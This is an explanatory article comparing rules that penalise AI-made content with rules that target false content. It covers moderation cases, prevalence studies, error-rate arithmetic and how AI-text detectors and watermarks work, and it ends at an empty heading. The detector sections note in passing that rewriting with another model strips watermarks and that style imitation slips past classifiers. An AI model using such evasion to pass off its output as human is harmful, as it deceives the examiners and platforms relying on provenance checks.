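# Filtering content by machine involvement or by accuracy: error rates, side effects and better signals

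## What is the difference between judging how content was made and judging whether it is true?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, and it has become an ordinary tool for writing and editing. Many social media moderators, examiners, publishers and search engine engineers now ask whether it had a part in making what people post or submit. If it did, they may remove the item, show it to fewer people, label it or, in a school, open a misconduct case. But they are usually worried that a post is false, an article is careless or a student did not do the work.

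An origin-based rule penalizes, labels or demotes content (shows it to fewer people) because of machine involvement, which means any use of generative AI in making it, from grammar correction to full generation. An accuracy-based rule does the same to content whose claims are false or misleading. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between warning labels. Process-based labels explain how an image was made, and harm-based labels warn that it could mislead. The paper points out that process-based labeling tends to cover a broad range of content, misleading or not, while harm-based labeling can be limited to deceptive content.

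Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Machine involvement comes in degrees. Content is AI-generated when a model produced the wording, and AI-assisted when a person wrote it and a model then edited, translated or polished it.

### Four cases

Origin and truth vary separately, so any item falls into one of four cells.

| | True | False or misleading |
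|---|---|---|
| Machine-made | An automated weather forecast | A July 2024 deepfake (a fabricated video of a real person) of President Biden cursing his opponents, under a fake PBS NewsHour label |
| Human-made | Biden's July 2024 letter announcing the end of his campaign | A 2023 clip of Biden, edited without AI into a loop so that he seems to touch his granddaughter indecently |

The forecast example comes from Google (2023), whose guidance for website owners lists sports scores, weather forecasts and transcripts as useful content that automation has long produced. The deepfake and letter examples come from *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024). Leibowicz heads media integrity work at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit.

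An origin-based rule works in two of these cells, catching the deepfake and leaving the letter alone. It fails in the other two, penalizing the forecast, which misleads nobody, and passing the looped clip.

The looped clip is a real case. In October 2022 Biden went to vote with his adult granddaughter, placed an "I Voted" sticker above her chest at her instruction and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that repeated the moment of contact, with a caption calling Biden a pedophile. Meta, which owns Facebook, had a rule against manipulated media, but it covered only video made or altered with AI in which people appear to say words they never said. The clip met neither condition and stayed up. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the rule did not cover the clip but criticized it as "inappropriately focused on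 how content has been created". Experts had told the Board that edits made without AI are common and not necessarily any less misleading. The Board recommended that the policy cover content regardless of how it was created or altered, and that Meta label such media instead of removing it when it breaks no other rule.

The case is better evidence of a gap in the rule than of harm from that gap. The Board thought the loop was so obvious that it was unlikely to fool an average viewer. But a subtler edit made with the same ordinary tools would have passed the rule just as easily.

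Meta made the opposite error a year later. In April 2024 it announced a "Made with AI" label for photos, and within months users were complaining that it was applied to photos with trivial edits, such as a background widened with an AI fill tool. Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" and suggested that it would take the amount of AI editing into account. Leibowicz doubts that the amount of editing is the right measure either, because a version of the Biden deepfake in which only the profanity was generated would misrepresent Biden just as much.

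Labels can lead readers to make both errors themselves. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how social media feeds could credit AI images, reports an earlier study of labels on AI images. The labels made participants more sceptical of true claims shown with a labelled image, and more receptive to false claims shown with human-made pictures. People can also doubt true content made by humans. When Biden's letter appeared, conspiracy theories spread about whether the signature was real. Public Knowledge's *A Policy Primer for Free Expression and Content Moderation, Part IV* uses the phrase "liar's dividend" for a related tactic, in which politicians dismiss true events as the work of AI.

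An accuracy-based rule makes no mistakes in the table, but in practice somebody has to find out what is true. That takes time and expertise, and it gives whoever does it power over what other people see. Leibowicz gives this as a reason why lawmakers so often write rules about technique, which avoid handing a few platforms more control over judgments about content. That is a real advantage, but rules about technique make the two errors.

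### What moderators, examiners and search engines want

In each main setting where these rules apply, machine involvement is a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what people care about, which differs by setting.

Moderators want to reduce harm and falsehood. The EU's Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines content moderation by its aim of addressing illegal content and content that breaks a service's own terms. The definition does not mention how the content was made. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, wants policy to address the harms of disinformation "no matter how they originate". For this reason it objects to a US bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which despite its name does not require that the content deceive anyone.

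Meta's newest rule falls somewhere between the two kinds. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that on December 2, 2026, the company announced that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio must carry a label, and that it will limit the reach of those that do not. Obviously unreal content and minimal edits are exempt. Covering only realistic content ties the rule more closely to the risk of deception, but the rule still doesn't depend on whether the content is true. Realistic AI illustrations need a label even when they are accurate, and labeled ones keep their reach under this rule even when they are false.

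Academic integrity rules are about who did the work, and accuracy hardly matters. A student's own essay is legitimate even if it is full of mistakes, unlike a faultless essay from a chatbot. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), advice from England's exam regulator, describes the problem as material that does not reflect learners' "own knowledge, skills or understanding" and that they submit as their own work. The UK exam boards' joint body, JCQ (2025), tells teachers to accept only work that is the student's own.

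In assessment, machine involvement is a much closer proxy for what matters, since the question is already who did the work. But an essay written by a parent or a paid ghostwriter involves no machine and still gives the examiner no evidence of the student's ability. Conversely, Ofqual notes that some qualifications are partly meant to assess the use of AI, so students may need access to it. It also warns that countermeasures can make an assessment less accurate. For example, learners without internet access may be unable to show the full range of their research skills.

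People who run a ranking system want useful results at the top. Google's 2023 guidance focuses on the quality of content "rather than how content is produced". Google noted that about ten years earlier, people had worried about a flood of mass-produced articles by human writers, yet nobody thought it reasonable to ban human writing in response. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) applied the same idea to spam, forbidding the mass production of low-value pages to manipulate rankings, whether people, automation or both produced them.

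Google has not treated machine text as harmless, even though it builds generative AI and so has a commercial reason to be relaxed about it. Rijo (2026), in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*, reports that Google added a warning to its guidance on October 1, 2026 that generative models predict likely sequences of words and do not retrieve facts. Google now calls it critical that a person check AI-generated material before publication. This advice applies because of how the text was made, but its aim is accuracy. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control Documents*, reports that the ranking principles Google published in November 2026 again give the goal as "helpful and relevant" results.

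### How anyone learns that a machine was involved, and what they do about it

Whoever enforces an origin-based rule needs evidence of origin, and there are five usual ways to get it.

- An AI detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether a model wrote it, by computing a score from the wording. It needs no cooperation from the writer.
- Self-disclosure means that the author declares the use of AI. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a paper on EU labelling law, describes the usual forms, such as an upload toggle or a disclosure field.
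- A watermark is a hidden pattern that the provider of an AI system builds into its output, so that matching software can find it later.
- Metadata is a record that travels with the file. The best-known standard is Content Credentials, from the industry coalition C2PA (2025), which binds a history of the file to it cryptographically.
- Human suspicion needs no technology at all. A teacher may notice that an essay does not sound like the student, and the *Senior leadership team briefing pack* on AI and coursework, which the UK government publishes for schools, advises the teacher to begin with a conversation in which the student explains the thinking behind the work. Platforms can collect suspicion in bulk: Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, reports that on July 30, 2026 the professional network LinkedIn added a button for reporting a post that "seems like AI slop".

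Self-disclosure, watermarks and metadata depend on the cooperation of the author or toolmaker, and Public Knowledge observes that bad actors are the least likely to adopt these methods or leave the traces in place. Detectors and suspicion don't need that cooperation, but they rely on inference and can be wrong about an honest writer. Ofqual therefore wants exam boards to treat technological tools "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants".

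None of the five bears directly on whether a claim is true. C2PA says its credentials show only whether the recorded history is well-formed and free from tampering, not whether it is true. A photograph with a genuine credential can still have a false caption.

The penalties range from mild to severe. For online services, the Digital Services Act lists demotion, demonetisation (cutting off the income that content earns), disabling access and removal. According to Gupta, Snapchat made fully AI-generated videos ineligible for recommendation in its short-video feed. Meta notifies creators whose reach it has limited, and they can recover it by disclosing AI use or asking for a review. Editors can reject a manuscript. In schools, the charge is malpractice, and the consequences listed in the briefing pack include possible disqualification and a permanent record.

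Even a label, which looks like the mildest of these, disadvantages the author. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the US and UK. People rated headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false.

### Counting the errors

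Arguments about these rules often go wrong because people quote one error rate when they need another. An invented example shows how the rates differ. Suppose a platform has 100 posts, divided as follows.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Human-made | 6 | 74 | 80 |

A detector looks at all 100 and flags 18 of them: 16 of the machine-made posts and 2 of the human-made ones.

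- The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the target class before anyone runs a test. Here 20 of 100 posts are machine-made, so it is 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of human-written items that the detector flags as AI: 2 of 80, or 2.5%.
- The false negative rate is the share of AI-written items that it fails to flag: 4 of 20, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of the items a filter is meant to catch that it does catch: 16 of 20, or 80%.
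- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the target class: 16 of 18, or about 89%. It depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, so the same software can be trustworthy in one place and misleading in another.

This filter detects machine involvement reasonably well. But suppose the platform installed it to reduce misinformation, and 3 of the 18 flagged posts are false. Its recall for misinformation is then 30%, because it catches 3 of the 10 false posts, and its positive predictive value is about 17%, because the other 15 flagged posts are true.

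A better detector would barely help. A flawless one would flag all 20 machine-made posts, catching 4 of the 10 false posts and penalizing 16 true ones. It would miss the other 6 false posts because they are human-made. If 5 of those 6 had been machine-made, it would have caught 9 of the 10 false posts but still penalized the same 16 true ones.

So the case for a rule based on how content was made depends largely on facts. These include whether machine-made content is more often false than human-made content, and by how much. They also include how often detectors err, which writers they wrongly flag, and what happens to those writers next. It also matters how the rule treats someone who came up with every idea in a text but used a model to translate it.

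Penalties also change behaviour. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop measuring what it did once people make it a target, which raises the question of how writers respond when machine involvement is penalised. Platforms and search engines have already chosen different policies, and their labels may or may not move readers' beliefs in the intended direction. Other signals, such as a source's record or fact-checkers' judgments, may track misinformation more closely than origin does. In some settings, examinations being the clearest candidate, machine involvement may itself be the right thing to police. Which settings are those, and how do they differ from the rest?

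## Is machine-made content more often false?

Machine involvement is a useful proxy for falsehood only if machine-made content is false more often than human-made content, and by enough to justify penalizing true machine-made content too. Researchers can test this in two ways. They can sample ordinary content, sort it by origin and check how much of each kind is false, or they can start with content already found to be false and count how much of it was machine-made. The second method is easier and supplies most of the evidence, but it can't show on its own that machine-made content is more likely to be false.

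### How much of the web a machine wrote or edited

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly samples of English-language pages from August 2022 to May 2025, taken from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of websites. The researchers ran the longest paragraph on each page through a commercial AI detector, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from close to zero before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

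In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure for a later date. Using 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, they estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages (pages that automated software can reach) contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The two results are compatible because Dolezal and colleagues counted what was new each month, while Visokay and colleagues counted everything online at one moment, including pages that people wrote years before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues also covered every language, and AI text is more common in English. They corrected for detector errors, partly by running the detector on pages from before 2022 to see how much human writing it flags.

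The AI share of all pages has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, but not evenly. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site. People probably visit well-connected sites more often, so the AI share of what they read may be below 24%.

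Both figures count pages that someone polished with a chatbot together with pages that a machine wrote. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) tried to isolate the second kind by looking for sites whose prose is mostly machine text with little human input. They judged each site on 15 of its pages and tested whether the method wrongly flagged sites that a model had only polished. Mostly machine-written sites made up 20.9% of those they sampled from Common Crawl between January and July 2026, and 13.6% of those that Bing returned for how-to questions in 2025. Both numbers are lower bounds, because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models.

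### Checking claims on ordinary pages

Dolezal and colleagues also tested accuracy. They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, extract up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics. Fifty people recruited online then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, disputed between sources or lacking enough evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of its claims that the checkers marked as refuted.

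The team then compared error rates across months. Months with more AI text tended to have slightly lower error rates (correlation −0.19). The p-value was 0.27, which means that a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about 27% of the time if the two were unrelated. These results don't support the idea that more AI text brings more errors, though a majority of the US adults the team surveyed believed something like this.

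This result is weak evidence because the checked sample was small. Each checker handled five articles, for a total of roughly 250 websites according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, while the full study covered about 10,000 web addresses a month. Spread evenly over 33 months, the checked sample comes to seven or eight pages and at most 38 claims a month.

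A calculation with invented error rates gives a sense of what such a sample can detect. Suppose 5% of the claims on human-written pages are false and 10% of those on AI pages. As the AI share rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 6.75%. With 38 claims a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly rate by almost 4 points in either direction, more than twice the rise expected over nearly three years. The expected correlation is about 0.13, but with 33 months it would have to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. So the test would usually fail to detect that AI pages had twice the error rate. It would probably have caught a much larger difference, such as 40% of claims on AI pages being false, so the result is mild evidence against the idea that AI text is mostly nonsense.

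Comparing months is also an indirect way to compare AI and human pages, because much else about the web changed between 2022 and 2025. Fact-checking several thousand claims from AI and human pages on the same subjects would be a far better test.

In an interview that The Decoder quotes, Dolezal raised a different concern about the result, that AI could still be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims". The method would miss those claims because the extraction step skips vague statements. It also doesn't count a claim as an error if the checkers found too little evidence, so a page full of confident but unverifiable generalities would get a perfect score.

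### Counting AI among known falsehoods

The largest study of how much misleading content is AI-generated uses posts from X, formerly Twitter. Users there can write Community Notes, short corrections that appear under misleading posts only when raters with differing perspectives agree they are helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers all 82,076 posts that received a helpful note between January 2023 and January 2025. Using a language model to read the notes, the study identified 6,024 posts (7.33%) whose notes referred to AI-generated content.

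This share is the upper limit on the misinformation that a rule based on origin could have caught. If X had used a perfect detector to delete every AI-made post in this dataset, it would have removed 6,024 misleading posts and left 76,052, a recall of about 7.3%. The remaining posts are not AI-made, so no detector of AI content could correctly flag them.

The most a perfect AI filter could catch depends somewhat on what one counts. The AI posts averaged 40% more views than the others, so they account for about 10% of the views that went to misleading posts. Subject makes a bigger difference. Only 3.8% of the AI posts were about health, against 11.2% of the rest, which implies that AI content made up about 2.6% of the misleading health posts. A perfect AI filter would therefore have been almost no help to a moderator worried about false medical claims. AI content made up about 13% of the misleading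 entertainment posts.

Drolsbach and colleagues also had a model rate how believable and how harmful each post was. It gave the lowest believability rating to 77% of the AI posts and 62% of the others, and the lowest harm rating to 38% and 28%. These ratings are estimates of how a general audience would react, and the model had been told that users had flagged every post as misleading, but human coders who compared pairs of posts mostly agreed with it. Even so, AI posts drew about 16% more reposts after the researchers controlled for topic, type of media, account size and several other factors. Some people may have reposted them as jokes, but the data don't show how many did so and how many believed them.

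### From a share to a risk

It is tempting to read 7.33% as good news about AI content, or as bad news, but it is neither until one knows how much of X is AI-made. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AI post is misleading equals the chance that a misleading post is AI-made, multiplied by the share of all posts that are misleading and divided by the share of all posts that are AI-made. Dividing both sides by the share of all posts that are misleading gives the relative risk:

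P(misleading | AI) / P(misleading) = P(AI | misleading) / P(AI)

The left side is how many times as likely an AI post is to be misleading as the average post. On the right, the numerator is 7.33%. Nobody has published the denominator for all of X over those two years, so the following two values are only illustrations.

- If 5% of all posts were AI-made, the relative risk is 7.33 / 5 = 1.47. AI posts were then about half again as likely to be misleading as the average post.
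- If 15% were AI-made, it is 7.33 / 15 = 0.49, and AI posts were about half as likely to be misleading.

If the comparison is with human-made posts alone instead of the average, the two ratios become 1.50 and 0.45. The ratio would be 1 if AI-made posts were 7.33% of all posts. The same count of misleading posts could therefore mean that AI-made posts are misleading more often or less often than human-made ones, depending on the AI share of all posts, which is missing.

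Even the unfavourable case gives a weak reason to penalize posts for their origin. Suppose 2% of all posts are misleading. A relative risk of 1.47 would mean 2.9% of AI posts are misleading, so a rule against AI posts would penalize about 33 harmless posts for each misleading one. Origin would be a good filter only if the relative risk were many times higher.

### What the notes leave out

The 7.33% is almost certainly too low as a measure of AI use. People who write notes mention AI when it is the reason a post misleads, as with a fake photograph made by a generator. When they correct a false claim about a vaccine, they will cite a health agency and have no reason to ask whether a chatbot phrased the claim, and few would be able to tell.

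The data fit this explanation. In the paper's breakdown by media type, AI content made up roughly 9% of the misleading posts with an image or video but only about 3% of those without any media. People may use AI less for text-only falsehoods on X, or note writers may fail to notice it, and the notes don't show which. Even for images, relying on the notes misses cases. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), which also used a model to examine the posts and images themselves, found no explicit mention of AI in about 40% of the notes on AI-generated images. If the count by Drolsbach and colleagues missed a similar proportion, the true share would be nearer 12%.

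Correcting for hidden AI text would raise the maximum possible recall, but it would not necessarily raise the estimated share of AI content that is false, because the denominator must also include unnoticed AI text in true posts. Dividing a count of only the conspicuous AI content in false posts by a detector's count of all AI content would understate that share.

### Newer counts

The dataset of Drolsbach and colleagues ends in January 2025. Since then, image and video generators have improved a great deal, and the AI share of misinformation has risen. Chrysidis and colleagues gathered more than 150,000 X posts whose notes concerned a misleading image or video, up to January 2026. The fullest running count in Europe is in *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026), a monthly report by the fact-checking network of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO).

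| Misleading items | Period | Share made or altered with AI |
|---|---|---|
| X posts with a helpful note (Drolsbach and colleagues) | January 2023 to January 2025 | 7.3% |
| X posts with a note on an image (Chrysidis and colleagues) | to January 2026 | 16.3% |
| X posts with a note on a video (Chrysidis and colleagues) | to January 2026 | 12.8% |
| Checks by 35 European organisations (EDMO) | September 2026 | 15% |

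The European share rose from 12% in October 2025 (NewsMeter's *OSINT Pulse*, 2025) to 14% in November (EDMO, 2025) and about 16% in December (EDMO, 2026). The November and December figures were both records when they appeared. The share must have reached about 20% in January 2026, because EDMO (2026) reported that February's 17% was three points lower than the month before. It was 15% in June, dropped in August and returned to 15% in September.

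News events drive some of these swings. In February, EDMO (2026) found many AI fakes about Ukrainian athletes at the Winter Olympics and about celebrities supposedly involved in the Epstein case. Wars are a steady source of AI fakes. GADMO's investigation *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* describes AI videos of Ukrainian soldiers in tears who announce that they will desert, some with millions of views. In September, fake images and videos of Ukrainians being dragged off to the front went viral in many European countries. AI content featured in that story and in one about floods in Nepal and Tibet, two of the five false stories that EDMO lists as the most widely circulated that month. AI may therefore account for more than 15% of the most visible falsehoods. Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI images on X were about one and a half times as common among the most viral misleading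 posts as among misleading image posts generally.

Fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading and that they can test, so the falsehoods they check aren't a random sample. AI fakes of public events often meet both conditions. Fact-checkers' verdicts on origin are also often uncertain, which a single percentage can hide. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that raised the possibility of AI. In 33 of them (29%), the fact-checkers stated without qualification that AI was involved. The researchers judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, often because the topic was trivial or too few people believed the claim. The other 46 had such potential, in areas that included online scams and social unrest.

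Most visual misinformation still involves no AI. Of the misleading images on X, 60% were authentic pictures with a false caption or context, and 23% were conventional edits. Of the misleading videos, 76% were authentic footage in a misleading context. Cheap AI generators have not displaced the reuse of old photos, because reusing a photo is free and takes seconds.

Machine origin is, however, a better sign of inaccuracy in pictures than in text. A generated image that purports to show a real event is misleading because of how it was made, whereas a generated sentence about the same event may be accurate. Dolezal and colleagues make a similar distinction and warn that their result for text may not carry over to images, since people have long treated photographs as evidence. A rule limited to realistic AI-generated images of real events would therefore penalize far fewer harmless items than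 a rule against AI text, though it would still miss miscaptioned photographs.

### The case that AI makes falsehood more common

There are good reasons to expect machine-made content to be false more often, though the evidence for a higher error rate is thin. Language models invent facts, which is why Google now tells site owners that a person must check AI-generated material before publication. A higher error rate is most plausible in text that nobody has checked, and prevalence studies that combine such text with polished human writing could hide the problem.

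The sites that He and Govindan identified are a plausible place to look for false content. They are more likely than other sites to sell goods and services, and less likely to belong to a person or an organisation. They seem to earn money from one-off visits and make less effort to bring readers back. Many share an owner. A publisher like this has little reputation to lose from an error. He and Govindan also note that malicious news and commentary sites have used machine text to spread election disinformation. But this is evidence about motives and opportunity, not error rates, and a site that exists to catch search traffic can still describe a product correctly.

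Cost is the stronger argument. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues write that better and more widely used tools have weakened the old barriers to producing misleading content at scale. He and Govindan's budget shows how low those barriers are for text. To test their method, they had commercial and open models rewrite about 15 pages on each of 1,172 websites with a spending limit of $300, which is at most 26 cents a site, or less than 2 cents a page. At the same rate, it would cost about $26 to produce 1,525 false pages, the number of fact-checks that the 35 European organisations in EDMO's count published in September.

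Volume on that scale can do harm even if AI content is no more likely to be false than human content. Suppose people publish 1,000 pages, of which 50 are false, and AI generators add 500 more with the same 5% error rate. There are now 75 false pages instead of 50, so fact-checkers have 50% more to deal with, even though the relative risk of AI content is 1. Deleting every AI page would undo the increase but also remove 475 accurate pages. A limit on mass production, like Google's spam rule, would target the volume directly, whether models or low-paid writers produced the pages.

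## How do AI detectors work, and how often are they wrong?

The estimates of how much web text is AI-made all rely on AI detectors, as does much of the enforcement of origin-based rules for text. Detectors differ widely in design and accuracy. The best commercial ones now flag very little human writing as AI-made, at least of the kind researchers can test, but how much AI text they miss varies sharply depending on which language model wrote it.

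### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and usually picks a likely one. Its text therefore tends to be more predictable, for itself and for similar models, than human writing is. Perplexity measures this. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, define the log-perplexity of a text s as:

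log PPL(s) = −(1/L) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the number of tokens and P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives the i-th token, given the tokens before it.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Using natural logarithms, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 1.39) / 4 = 1.04. If the last token is instead an unusual word with a probability of 0.001, its term becomes 6.91 and the average rises to 2.42. A detector with a threshold of 1.5 would classify the first phrase as machine-written and the second as human-written.

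The method fails on human writing that is predictable. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which is predictable to language models because it is in their training data. The problem is real, although Emi and Spero's company, Pangram Labs, sells a rival kind of detector.

An unusual request causes the opposite error. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the average for human writing, because the subject is so unlikely. A simple perplexity test would have classified it as human.

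Binoculars, the method that Hans and colleagues propose, corrects for the subject. It runs the text through two similar models and computes a second quantity, the cross-perplexity, which measures how unpredictable one model's guesses are for the other:

log X-PPL(s) = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ P₁(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × log P₂(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, so the result at each position depends on the models' predictions there, not on the word the writer chose. The Binoculars score is log PPL divided by log X-PPL. A low score means the writer's words were predictable compared with what a model would have written at the same points. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it.

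In 2024, the free detector Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human text, but it has done worse in later tests. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught 73% of the AI text in a standard English benchmark and 34% of texts people had co-written with current models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested Binoculars and three other free detectors on scientific abstracts that 23 models had rewritten. Each detector missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites.

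### Training a classifier on examples

Most leading commercial detectors instead learn the difference from examples. Emi and Spero describe how they trained Pangram's.

1. They gathered about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier and set aside about 4 million for testing.
2. For each human document in a starting set, they had a language model write a counterpart of the same kind, length and topic. For a restaurant review, for example, the request specified the same business and star rating. This stops the classifier from relying on subject or length.
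3. They trained a neural network to tell the two kinds apart.
4. They ran it on the rest of the human documents and collected those that it wrongly flagged. They added these "hard negatives" to the training set with a new AI counterpart for each, and trained again.
5. They repeated this until the results stopped improving.

The fourth step matters most. Adding randomly chosen documents stopped helping after about 40,000 per type of writing, because the network already classified most of them correctly. The company reports that mining for hard negatives cut the false positive rate on the reserved documents from 2.29% to 0.02%.

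A watermark check is independent of style. In the scheme that Emi and Spero summarise, the provider's model favours certain "green" tokens, and anyone who knows which tokens are green can count them. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 150 would be seven standard deviations above that, which practically never happens by chance. But rewriting the text with another model can remove the watermark.

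### What a score of 100% means

Detectors often report a percentage, which is easy to misread. Pangram splits longer documents into windows, classifies each window and combines the results. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), which applied Pangram to financial analysts' reports, gives the threshold for splitting as 400 words. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) defines a book's AI score as the share of its windows labeled anything other than "Human Written".

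If a detector splits a 1,200-word essay into four 300-word windows and flags all four, the essay scores 100%, even though each window may contain sentences that the student wrote. Spero (2025) explains in *What to do when a student submission is flagged as AI* that a 99% score for a segment means the company is 99% confident that AI generated some portion of it. Text labeled as AI-assisted also counts as flagged, so an essay that a student wrote and a model polished throughout can also score 100%. A text that fits into one window can only score 0% or 100%.

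In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer complains that many readers take "100% AI" to mean that the software is 100% certain. Pangram reports confidence separately, as high, medium or low. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the company's documentation warns that this label "is not a calibrated probability estimate". So neither the percentage nor the label gives the probability that an accusation is correct, which also depends on the base rate of AI writing among the texts checked.

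According to the documentation for version 4.1, the software is not meant to judge AI translations or reference lists, and extracting text from a PDF can cause errors (*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, 2026). A university that uploads a whole thesis as a PDF could easily run into problems with both the reference list and the text extraction.

### The failures of 2023

Detectors got a bad reputation in 2023, and at the time they deserved it. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier that year because it was so inaccurate. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) tested GPTZero, an early commercial detector, on academic abstracts. GPTZero correctly identified 98.1% of the human abstracts but only 24.3% of those by ChatGPT, so it labelled most of the ChatGPT abstracts human. Other detectors mistook human writing for AI, and several did so much more often with people writing in a second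 language. Vanderbilt University switched off the detector from Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023.

Some of this old software is still around. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested a free detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of human passages as AI-written. A free detector this old is a poor guide to current commercial products, but anyone who tries one will conclude that detection doesn't work.

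### Tests by people who don't sell detectors

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 human-written passages in six genres: news, blogs, novels, résumés, Amazon reviews and restaurant reviews. They had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage. At a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's scale, the three commercial detectors compared as follows.

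| | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |

A threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for each detector, so Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap, which is the highest false positive rate a user will accept, such as 0.5%. The user sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap on texts known to be human, then compares how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector to meet the 0.5% cap without missing much more AI text. GPTZero's false positive rate stayed at 0.7% for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Its scores must nearly all lie close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold gives a user little control.

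The cap is useful because it makes an institution state how many wrong accusations it will tolerate. At 0.5%, a university that checks 10,000 human essays accepts that up to 50 may be wrongly flagged. But half of the human passages in this test were excerpts from old novels, and a cap set on one kind of text may not hold on another. Visokay and colleagues set a free version of Pangram's model to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

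Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a harder test on the versions available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. It then had three leading models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) write new passages in two ways. In the first, each model was given five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style. In the second, it was given only a plain request on the same topic, such as a short story about a lost dog. Each method produced 297 passages.

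| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

Error rates differed widely between genres. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, about 10% of the human fiction in the test. Imitations of scientific writing were the hardest to catch, with the three detectors missing 24% to 29% of them. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's overall miss rate to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%.

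Ordinary applicants' essays are closer to what an examiner reads. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested detectors on pre-ChatGPT applications to an American master's programme, each of which required five essays. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. These rates are per applicant. If the errors were independent, Pangram's rate would be about 0.06% per essay. Both detectors' rates rose considerably when "mixed" verdicts also counted as flags.

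### How many human texts a test needs

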